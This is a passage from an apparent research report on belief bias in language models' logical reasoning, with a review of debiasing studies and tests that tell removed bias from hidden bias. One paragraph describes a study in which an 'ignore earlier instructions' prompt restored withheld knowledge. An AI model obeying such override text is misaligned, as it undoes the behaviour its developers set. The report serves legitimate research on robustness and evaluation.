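Steering vectors show that a direction matters, but not how the network computes it. Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced the computation in more detail in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, using GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it valid syllogisms with the last word missing, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and checked whether it gave C a higher probability than B as the next word.

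They located the relevant parts by activation patching, which involves running the model on an altered argument, restoring one activation at a time from the original run, and checking which ones bring back the right answer. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, first push the model towards B because B followed "All A are" earlier in the text. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A later head uses this information to suppress B, and further heads carry C to the end. The model therefore reaches the right answer by correcting an initial bias towards B, not by applying a rule of logic.

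Kim and colleagues then tested whether the same circuit handles real words. Disabling it lowered performance on both true and false premises, so the model needs the circuit in both cases. When they kept only the circuit and disabled the other heads, performance largely recovered on arguments with true premises but not on arguments with false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Heads outside the circuit must therefore contribute to the answer when the content is unbelievable.

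Another test changed only the subject, for example replacing "pilots" with another noun. This should not affect whether C or B comes next. The change had almost no effect when the arguments used letters, but with real words it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.66 in log-odds. The effect varied widely between arguments.

These results suggest that a model can have a mechanism that works on an argument's form and still be biased, because other parts of the network also influence its answers. But the results come from a small model completing valid arguments, and don't cover whether the model accepts invalid ones. In larger models, more attention heads contributed, and in more complicated ways.

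Bertolazzi and colleagues compared prompts, so their vectors don't show what training does. The obvious next step is to compute the same vectors for LLaMA-3 8B before and after the fine-tuning on pseudo-words that nearly eliminated its errors in 2024. If the bias fell but the two vectors stayed as similar as before, and the plausibility vector still flipped judgements of validity, the training would probably have worked in much the same way as a chain of thought.

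Kim and colleagues compared GPT-2 Medium with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on argumentative texts, and found that the two models' activation patterns were almost indistinguishable. The fine-tuning seems to have left the circuit unchanged. But those texts were meant to teach critical thinking in general, and training on examples deliberately chosen so that belief and logic conflict might change the circuit more.

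## When earlier debiasing was checked, had the bias gone?

Some researchers who tried to remove other biases from language models later checked the result with a second measurement. Most of these studies concern gender, race or shortcuts in inference datasets, so they are indirect evidence about content bias. They do show how often a bias that seems to be gone turns up in another measurement, and when that finding is less worrying than it looks.

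### Gender in word embeddings

The best-known check dates from 2019 and concerns word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from text. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its projection on a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They then subtracted that projection from every word that isn't gendered by definition. If w is a word's vector and g is the gender direction, with length 1, the new vector is

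w′ = w − (w·g)g

Its projection on g is exactly zero, so by this measure the bias has gone. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained new embeddings with a loss that pushed gender information into a single coordinate, which users could then leave out.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested both methods. It took the 500 words that had been most biased towards each gender and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters, without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others, with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

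The reason is easy to see for the first method. Ignoring any rescaling, the similarity of two debiased words w and u is

w′·u′ = w·u − (w·g)(u·g)

If "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a projection of 0.2, removing it lowers their similarity by only 0.04. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to other stereotypically female jobs.

Gonen and Goldberg showed that a system built on these embeddings could use the remaining bias to discriminate, but they did not test whether any system did. The most female-biased words also included "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose meanings relate to women, so making that association unrecoverable would make an embedding worse.

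The same difficulty is greater for plausibility. A useful model has to know that labradors are dogs, so a classifier should be able to tell from its activations which conclusions are true, whether or not the model is biased. The more relevant lesson for content bias is that a method can reduce one measure of bias to zero while leaving most of the bias it was supposed to indicate. A penalty on the total content effect could do the same.

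### Passing one test and failing another

Developers now train chat models to avoid stereotypes, and the models do well on tests that are openly about stereotypes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 an existing benchmark of questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information.

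They then gave eight models a list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and told them to write one label after each word. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

The bias score is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if every pairing goes against it. In one response, GPT-4 put "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, the researchers found biases on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

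The associations also correlated with biased decisions. The models had to divide tasks between two people, such as leading a workshop on weddings and leading one on management. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory choice rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each one-unit increase in the association score. But GPT-4 paired the words and then made the decision in the same prompt, so the pairings may have influenced the decision. It was less biased when a question concerned only one person. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities.

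The two kinds of test differ in more than directness. The benchmark let GPT-4 answer that it couldn't tell, but a model told to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" has little to go on except association. A syllogism's form always settles the answer, so a model never needs plausibility to choose. I therefore wouldn't conclude from these results that models with good syllogism scores must still be biased. But the results do show that a near-perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on a harder or less direct test of the same bias.

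*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test, with and without reasoning, on newer models that have since been superseded. It covered 15 of the stereotypes and ran the test 50 times for each.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
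| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that difference. Claude's drop is easier to attribute to reasoning, because the researchers only switched a setting. They also tried neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce those associations in the same way, so it probably doesn't weaken learned associations in general. More likely, it lets some models recognise a stereotype and avoid it, which would make this another case of overriding a bias.

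### Losses that debias inference models

Natural language inference is closer to judging syllogisms, and researchers in that area developed training objectives to stop models from using shortcuts. One common shortcut is to answer "entails" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. This gives the wrong answer when, for example, the premise is "The nurse near the judge slept" and the hypothesis is "The judge slept".

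These objectives use a second, weaker model, called the bias model, to learn the shortcut. It may see only features such as word overlap, or it may be too small or have too little training to learn much else. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested three ways of using the bias model to train a main model.

Debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that the bias model gets right. If p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to the correct answer, the loss on one example is

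L = −(1 − p_b)^γ ln p_m

With γ set to 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the bias model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 0.64 if it gives it 20%. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales them to add up to 1, and trains the combination to be right. With two possible answers, this amounts to adding log-odds:

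log-odds (combined) = log-odds (bias model) + log-odds (main model)

The bias model already supplies the evidence from the shortcut, so the main model only has to supply the rest. After training, the main model is used alone. In the earlier worked example on skewed data, a bias model given only the conclusions would supply the plausibility term and leave the main model to learn the form term, as a developer would want.

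Confidence regularisation first trains a teacher model on the task in the usual way. It then lowers the confidence of the teacher's predictions on examples where the bias model is confident, and trains a new model to match the resulting predictions.

A bias model trained from scratch can learn only shortcuts that work in its training data. On the SemEval syllogisms, where plausibility hardly predicts validity, it would learn almost no content bias. To use these losses there, a developer would need a bias model that had already acquired the bias in pretraining.

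Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, with each loss. They tested it on HANS pairs whose words overlap but whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. They also trained a linear probe on the model's activations to detect whether the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise. They scored the probe by compression, which measures how much the activations shorten a description of the correct labels. A compression of 1 means the activations don't help, and higher values mean the information is easier to extract. The table shows results for the most accurate model trained on MNLI with each loss.

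| Training | Compression | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Product of experts | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Information about overlap was easiest to extract from the models whose answers relied on it least. Raising γ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, also made overlap easier to extract. Other results were less consistent. Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, but each correlation used only six to eight models, and none would be significant alone by the usual test. On another dataset, SNLI, two of the debiased models did better on HANS than the ordinary model but had lower compression.

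The greater extractability in the table may not mean that debiasing only hid the bias, and Mendelson and Belinkov wrote that it is "not necessarily a bad trait". A model that has learned not to rely on overlap may still need to detect it to determine when to use word order. The last column, which doesn't depend on a probe, is better evidence of a remaining bias. Even the best model was wrong on 42% of the pairs where overlap misleads.

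### Information that is present but not used

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with the version Meta had trained to be safe and helpful, and found that the trained version showed less racial bias when questioned openly but more in its word associations. When the models were asked openly whether black people were associated with guilt, weapons or other negative things, agreement fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the trained one. When they were asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with such terms, the share of stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected from random pairing.

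When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the trained model made stereotyped pairings only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues suspected that the model was processing the two words as colours, which did not activate its safety training. In the smaller 8-billion-parameter model, they replaced the activations for the two words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", and stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced the figure to 42.4%.

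Representing race more strongly made the model less biased, so using a probe for racial information to measure bias would have led to the opposite conclusion. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret than the result of replacing activations, because the training answers also included discussion of discrimination and may simply have made the model more careful. The researchers counted any pairing that could plausibly be read as racial, so some of the original pairings may reflect the ordinary use of "black" for bad things and "white" for good things.

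Something similar could happen with plausibility. In the 2022 study, people and most of the models were more sensitive to logical form when a conclusion was unbelievable. A model that clearly encodes a conclusion as false might be more likely to check the argument, so erasing that information could make its judgements worse.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's answers change. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) changed the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of language model. The model's bias on later tasks changed too, so it was using that information. Steering with the plausibility vector is the same kind of experiment, with the limits described in the previous section.

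### Retraining

Another check is to train the debiased model a little more and see whether the bias comes back. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy gap between men and women followed job stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.76 between the gap in each occupation and its share of women. Dropping examples until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women cut the correlation to 0.32.

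They then froze the rest of the debiased network and retrained only its last layer, and the correlation rose back to 0.70. The balanced data had apparently changed mainly how the last layer used gender, while the layers below still supplied it. There was already a sign of this, since a probe could extract gender nearly as easily from the balanced model as from the original. But a measure of whether a predicted occupation was equally reliable for men and women, which had improved from 9.45 to 1.22, rose only to 1.32 after retraining.

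Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined more closely which abilities remain after fine-tuning. In one experiment, a small transformer learned in pretraining to count particular letters, mostly a's. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that could contain exactly one more b than a. The model could get those right by counting the a's and adding one. When they removed between 5 and 15 neurons from a model fine-tuned in small steps, it could count a's again. They call a small addition to an existing ability, like this one, a "wrapper".

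They also trained small models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them not to write plot twists. In the two most successful cases, only 12% of stories had a twist, the same as for a control model pretrained on stories without twists. Then they trained all the models to write twists. After 30 steps, 44% and 56% of the two fine-tuned models' stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 81%, 69% and 44%. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The training loss is more reliable evidence of the same difference, since it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models to a level that the control never reached.

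These results concern abilities, and a bias may behave differently. A model that can identify true statements and follow an argument already has the abilities that belief bias requires, so it might learn the bias quickly from skewed examples even if it had never been biased before. Without a control like the one in the story experiment, fast relearning would therefore be weak evidence that the bias had survived debiasing.

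Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a control of this kind in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test how much can be learned from a model's outputs. They pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same output probabilities as the English-only one, on both Korean and English text, until the difference was close to zero. The bilingual model now behaved like a model that had never been trained on Korean, yet it relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. The same happened with multiplication and division.

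This is the clearest evidence that behaving like an unbiased model is not enough to show that the bias has gone. Even if a model judged the validity of every argument in a test exactly as an unbiased model would, the bias might still be easy to bring back.

### Cases where the removal held

Orgad and colleagues also debiased a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and most of the improvement lasted. The system had scored 6.63 points better on sentences that fitted occupational stereotypes than on sentences that went against them. Removing names from the training data and adding gender-swapped copies of the examples cut the gap to 2.42 points, and it rose only to 2.86 after they retrained the last layer. This time the probe had also found less gender information. Swapping the genders in training examples is much like pairing the same argument form with believable and unbelievable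 content, so this may be the most encouraging of these cases for the methods in this report.

Changes during pretraining have had some success too. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried two changes on BERT. They used counterfactual data with the genders changed, and they increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so makes it harder to rely on any one association between words. In the first three rows of the table, a lower number means a weaker link between gender and occupation.

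| Measure | Original | More dropout | Counterfactual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy on pronouns | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The improvements on the first two tasks appeared after the models were fine-tuned, and Webster and colleagues report that the changed models were also more resistant to relearning the correlations than the original. But neither change helped with the biographies, the only one of these bias tests that used real text. Dropout also reduced accuracy somewhat.

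Lee and colleagues found a more thorough method. They took a model that had been trained to suppress Korean and used its outputs to train a new network with random weights. The new network learned the English but was much slower to relearn Korean than the suppressed model, and in some cases about as slow as a model that had never seen any. A cheaper version only partly erases the old network. It starts from the weights

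θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network is lost and β sets the strength of the noise. It then trains the damaged network to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. At its strongest, this version held up as well as retraining on filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation. It did less well when the researchers used it to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model. There it lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

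Distillation can also help a behaviour withstand a counter-prompt. In *DUET* (2026), a prompt made a model withhold what it knew about Harry Potter, and its score on those questions fell from 40.0 to 4.5. A second prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. When the researchers distilled the same behaviour into the model's weights, the second prompt only raised the score from 6.0 to 7.3. By analogy, debiased reasoning might be harder to undo if it were trained into a model rather than prompted, although a counter-prompt is a much weaker test than retraining.

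A fresh network would probably not get rid of content bias as cleanly as it got rid of Korean. A network can learn from English text without picking up Korean, but almost any text teaches it what is plausible, and it needs that knowledge. If models become biased because valid arguments in ordinary text tend to have true conclusions, a new network trained on ordinary text could learn the bias again, even from a teacher that judged every syllogism correctly. The text used for distillation would probably have to include many valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones.

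## What tests would tell a removed bias from a hidden one?

Debiasing methods for other biases often succeeded on the measure that guided them but failed on another. Anyone who trains a model to judge arguments by their form therefore has to test it in ways the training did not target. If the bias is gone, plausibility no longer influences the model's judgements of validity, even when an argument's form is hard to recognise. But there are at least four ways a model can score well while plausibility still influences its judgements.

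| What hides the bias | Tests that could expose it | Sign that the bias is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is near its ceiling | Harder arguments; answer probabilities as well as choices | Errors return mainly where belief and form conflict, or the model is less sure of its answer there |
| A strong form cue outweighs plausibility | Longer arguments; answers without written reasoning; steering along the plausibility direction | The gap between plausible and implausible conclusions reopens, or steering changes judgements of validity |
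| The model has learned how to respond to the test format | Reversed questions; free generation of conclusions; the Wason task, propositional logic and probability | The bias appears in the new format |
| An opposite bias offsets it | Separate results for each form and each degree of plausibility; swapping the nouns | Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average |
| Any of these | Further training on ordinary text | The bias returns faster than a model without it would learn it |

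### Easy logic and strong form cues

When accuracy is near its ceiling, researchers can still detect a bias by comparing answer probabilities as log-odds. In the earlier worked example, a strong form cue narrowed the gap between plausible and implausible conclusions to 99% versus 95%. In log-odds these are 5.2 and 3.0, and the difference of 2.2 is as large as it was with the weak cue.

This works best for direct answers. After a chain of thought, the probability of the final word is close to 100% either way, so researchers could instead sample 50 chains of thought for each argument and count how many end in "valid".

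Lampinen and colleagues suggested that language models may have learned a control mechanism that selects between an intuitive answer and a logical one, and that context and training could develop it further. A model with better control would make fewer belief-biased errors, but it would still produce the intuitive answer and have to override it. Researchers can make overriding harder by asking for a direct answer, capping the length of the reasoning or adding steps to the argument.

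Adding steps to the test arguments may not be enough to expose a hidden bias. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on six datasets, including a new one with nine patterns of propositional logic, the logic of "if", "or" and "not". The models were right 72% of the time when the conclusion matched real-world facts and 58% when it contradicted them. In patterns containing an "if", the researchers also inserted extra steps between the premises and the conclusion. Accuracy fell only a little as the arguments grew, and the gap between conclusions that matched the facts and those that contradicted them stayed about the same.

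Negation mattered much more. The gap was small for "if A then B; A; so B" but exceeded 30 points for "A or B; not A; so B". Testing a debiased model only on simple affirmative arguments therefore misses the arguments where the bias is largest. However, these comparisons cover only valid arguments. The same gap would appear whether a model had become less likely to call any argument with a false conclusion valid or had become worse at logic, and invalid arguments are needed to tell the two apart.

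Joishy and colleagues also found that asking a model whether the conclusion was true before asking whether it followed cut the average gap from 14 points to 7. The same question could be used to test a debiased model. If plausibility no longer influences the model, asking about truth first should make no difference.

A more direct test is steering, in which researchers would push the model's activations along its plausibility direction and see whether its judgements of validity change. The push should be no larger than the natural difference in activations between plausible and implausible versions of the same argument, since a very large push might change an unbiased model's answer too. A push of the same size in a random direction would serve as a control.

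### Responses learned for one format

A system can also pass because it recognises the test. An extreme case is the system in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which rewrites each syllogism in a standard form and uses a deterministic program to judge whether it is valid. Its measured bias on English arguments fell to zero, but this is no evidence that the language model became less biased, because the program made the judgments. The model would still have to judge any argument that the program couldn't parse.

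Fine-tuning can do something similar less visibly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a model's fine-tuning data, each asking whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, its judgements became inverted, with the evidence pointing towards "AI" more strongly for human messages than for AI ones. Testing only on new items similar to the training examples would have made the training look like a complete success.

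Reversing the question is an easy check. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and also whether it was a mistake. A model that is reluctant to recommend tools should tend to answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, while a model that prefers the word "no" will favour it both times. For four of 16 models, a preference for "no" explained most of the apparent reluctance. With syllogisms, researchers could ask whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and then whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false.

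In a free-generation test, the model gets two premises and writes a conclusion instead of judging one it is given. Researchers count how often it writes a believable conclusion that does not follow. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found signs that people judge and generate conclusions by different processes. Two invalid forms that people found unusually hard to judge had been relatively easy in studies where people generated the conclusions themselves. A model's results might differ between the two tasks for similar reasons, so researchers need scores on both tasks from before the debiasing.

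Another generation task is to build a counterexample, a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) includes this among three tests of formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the conclusions that followed 96% of the time but built a correct counterexample only 13% of the time. Qwen3-32B, which wrote much longer reasoning, scored 97% and 89%. A model can apparently judge validity accurately but do poorly on a closely related task, although some of the failures may have come from the strict answer format.

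On the same benchmark, average accuracy on validity was 81.1% with English words and 82.8% with nonsense words. These similar scores don't show that content bias is absent, because few people or models have a prior belief about whether the events in the English sentences happened. One sentence, for example, describes a human chasing a donkey that chased it. A test of content bias needs statements that the model already considers true or false.

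Rabern and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate sentences into logical notation. Its translation accuracy rose by 80.7 points, but its accuracy on validity fell by 4.3 points. Training in one logical skill may thus fail to improve another that seems to depend on it. If debiasing on syllogisms doesn't carry over to a different task, the model may have kept its bias or may just lack the other skill, so successful transfer is much more informative than failure.

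The Wason task is a useful target because the model has to choose cards instead of judging a conclusion. Successful debiasing should narrow the advantage of realistic rules by improving performance on arbitrary ones, not by making the model worse on realistic ones. Probability problems can test for bias too. Suppose that 80% of the sheep on an island are black and the rest are white, and a witness who names the colour correctly 75% of the time reports a white sheep. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was white is

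(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 43%

If the colours are swapped throughout, the right answer is still 43%, but now for a black sheep. If a model gives a higher figure for the white sheep than for the black one, its knowledge of ordinary sheep is affecting the calculation.

### An opposite bias

Training on false statements could overcorrect a model's bias, so that it accepts implausible conclusions too readily. The best fine-tuned LLaMA in the 2024 pseudo-word experiment did better on unbelievable arguments than on believable ones, although this may be due to chance. If a model overcorrects on some argument forms and keeps its old bias on others, the two can cancel out and give an average content effect (CE) of zero.

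Reporting each form separately would reveal this, provided each has enough test items. Varying the plausibility of the conclusions would also help, because a correction learned from absurd conclusions such as "some dogs are cats" may be too strong for mildly doubtful ones. If plausibility has no influence, the rate of "valid" answers should be the same at every level of plausibility. With an offsetting bias, the rate would probably differ between some levels.

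### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the judge's readiness to give one answer. Applied to syllogisms, it assumes that every argument seems strong to some degree and that the judge answers "valid" whenever this apparent strength exceeds a threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones.

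Let H be the share of valid arguments that the judge calls valid (the hit rate) and F the share of invalid arguments that the judge calls valid (the false-alarm rate). The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96. In the standard version, which Dong and colleagues also use, sensitivity d′ and criterion c are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

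Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for valid and invalid arguments, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold for answering "valid" relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means a bias toward answering "invalid".

Bertolazzi and colleagues report Qwen3-14B's accuracies when it answers directly. These accuracies give one pair of rates for plausible conclusions and another for implausible ones. In each pair, F is 100% minus the accuracy on invalid arguments.

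| Qwen3-14B | Plausible conclusions | Implausible conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| H | 97.33% | 60.92% |
| F | 9.17% | 2.94% |
| z(H) | 1.93 | 0.28 |
| z(F) | −1.33 | −1.89 |
| d′ | 3.26 | 2.17 |
| c | −0.30 | 0.81 |

The threshold is 1.11 units higher for implausible conclusions, and the model is also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If only the threshold had moved, the model would have accepted about 80% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, instead of 61%.

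The percentages are consistent with cells of 75 to 120 arguments, so the estimates are considerably uncertain. The 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5 for the difference in c and roughly 0.2 to 2.0 for the difference in d′. The model made only two errors on valid arguments with plausible conclusions, and one fewer would have raised d′ for plausible conclusions from 3.26 to 3.55. The evidence for a shift in threshold is therefore fairly strong, but the loss of sensitivity might be small.

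These measures can detect a bias that CE misses. If Qwen3-14B's sensitivity rose to 6 for both kinds of conclusion and its two thresholds stayed the same, CE would fall from 0.213 to below 0.01, but the difference in c would still be 1.11. CE also changes if the model becomes more willing to answer "valid" in general. Lowering both thresholds by one unit would cut CE to 0.142, although plausibility would matter as much as before.

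Such general shifts are easy to produce. Dong and colleagues moved models' criteria by steering their activations, then made the shift permanent by training each model on the outputs of its steered copy. Neither method significantly changed sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion. Debiasing studies should therefore report both sensitivity and criterion, separately for plausible and implausible conclusions.

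Signal detection does not fully avoid the problem of ceiling accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B accepted all 75 valid arguments with plausible conclusions, so d′ cannot be calculated directly because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of valid arguments, and adjusts false alarms in the same way. It gives d′ values of 2.93 for plausible conclusions and 2.25 for implausible ones, with criteria of −1.01 and 0.85. But the 2.93 depends on the size of the test, and ten times as many arguments with the same accuracies would have given about 3.66. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with hit rates near 100%, and warns that differences in d′ then reflect only the false-alarm rates.

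### Does belief impair reasoning or shift the threshold?

Psychologists have argued over the same question about people. In the 1983 experiment, participants accepted 92% of valid arguments and 92% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. The difference in acceptance rates was therefore zero for believable conclusions and 38 points for unbelievable ones, and many theorists concluded from this that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions.

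Dube, Rotello and Heit objected in 2010 that subtracting percentages is misleading. In an example from Trippas and colleagues, one judge accepts 84% of valid and 50% of invalid arguments, and a more cautious judge accepts 31% and 7%. The differences are 34 and 24 points, but both judges have a d′ of about 1 and differ only in their thresholds.

To avoid relying on a single threshold, Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each judgement. Counting only very confident "valid" answers gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, counting less confident ones too gives another, and so on. When plotted, these pairs form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The points for believable and unbelievable arguments fell on nearly the same curve, which suggests that belief had changed the threshold but not sensitivity.

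Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the same data would arise if believable conclusions made every argument, valid or invalid, seem stronger. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, note that in the standard model this explanation is mathematically identical to a change in the threshold for accepting an argument. To separate the two, they showed 40 people only arguments with believable conclusions and 39 others only arguments with unbelievable ones. If belief changed only the apparent strength, each group could set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the bias should disappear. But the believable group still accepted more arguments, 82% of valid and 58% of invalid ones, compared with 75% and 34% in the other group. Stephens and colleagues concluded that people demand stronger evidence for an unbelievable conclusion, though this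 assumes that people adjust their thresholds to the arguments they are shown.

The largest analysis, in which Trippas and colleagues combined 22 studies with 993 participants, supports a shift in threshold on average. It estimated sensitivity at 0.62 for believable arguments and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a difference well within the uncertainty. But the average may hide opposite effects in different people. In one of the studies, the 111 participants who solved at least one of three trick questions measuring analytic thinking had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who solved none, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55. Belief may therefore affect the reasoning of people who try to work through the logic, and mostly shift the threshold of those who don't.

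A single pair of rates for each kind of conclusion can't settle the matter. The formula for d′ assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in apparent strength. Call their spreads σ_V and σ_I. Moving the threshold changes z(H) in proportion to 1/σ_V and z(F) in proportion to 1/σ_I, so one judge with two thresholds could produce both pairs of rates for Qwen3-14B if

σ_I / σ_V = (1.93 − 0.28) / (−1.33 + 1.89) ≈ 3

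The apparent loss of sensitivity would then be only a change of threshold. The two spreads are about equal in people, but they may not be in a language model. Averaging can also mislead. In the experiment by Stephens and colleagues, the overall rates give a d′ of 0.71 for believable arguments and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, but when they fitted their model to the confidence ratings, they found no difference in sensitivity.

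Language models make this problem easier to solve because each direct answer comes with a probability. Researchers can record the log-odds of "valid" for every argument, then vary the threshold to trace the whole ROC curve. This would show whether plausibility changes sensitivity, the threshold or both. It would not show whether plausibility makes an argument look stronger or lowers the standard for accepting it. That distinction matters less here than in theories of human reasoning, because a removed bias requires both effects to be absent.

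### What a perfect score leaves open

If a model's true error rate is p, its chance of making no errors in n independent arguments is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on n arguments, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The English SemEval test has about 48 arguments per cell, so a model with no errors in a cell could still have an error rate of 6% there. One error in 48 raises the limit to about 9.5%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 arguments without a mistake.

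The limit for CE is somewhat tighter. If a model makes no errors where belief and form agree, CE is its average error rate in the two cells where they conflict. Those cells together contain about 96 arguments, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still have a true CE of about 0.03.

Small differences near a perfect score are just as uncertain. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100.0% on arguments where belief and logic agree and 98.6% on arguments where they conflict. There were 78 arguments of the second kind, so the gap is about one argument.

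These limits also assume that the arguments are independent and typical of the ones that matter. A hundred syllogisms built from ten sets of nouns give less evidence than a hundred with different nouns, because a model that has trouble with one set may fail on every argument that uses it. No number of short syllogisms can rule out errors on longer arguments or arguments of other forms.

### A decisive experiment

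A program can generate as many syllogisms as researchers need, so training takes most of the resources in a good experiment. Researchers could start with an open-weight model whose direct answers show a clear bias, and fine-tune copies of it on four datasets with the same number of tokens and the same answer format.

- Real words: the conclusions are plausible in all the valid and invalid arguments.
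- Pseudo-words: the same forms, with invented nouns.
- Counterfactual: half of the valid and half of the invalid arguments have implausible conclusions.
- Unrelated: yes-or-no questions about something else, such as arithmetic.

The unrelated set would show the effect of further training by itself, and the real-word set would show the effect of practice in logic. In the simple model used earlier, only the counterfactual set directly reduces the weight on plausibility.

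The model should be fine-tuned on each dataset with several random seeds. With five runs per dataset, the difference between two datasets' mean results must be at least about one and a half times the standard deviation between seeds to be statistically significant. Twenty fine-tuning runs are feasible for a model of moderate size.

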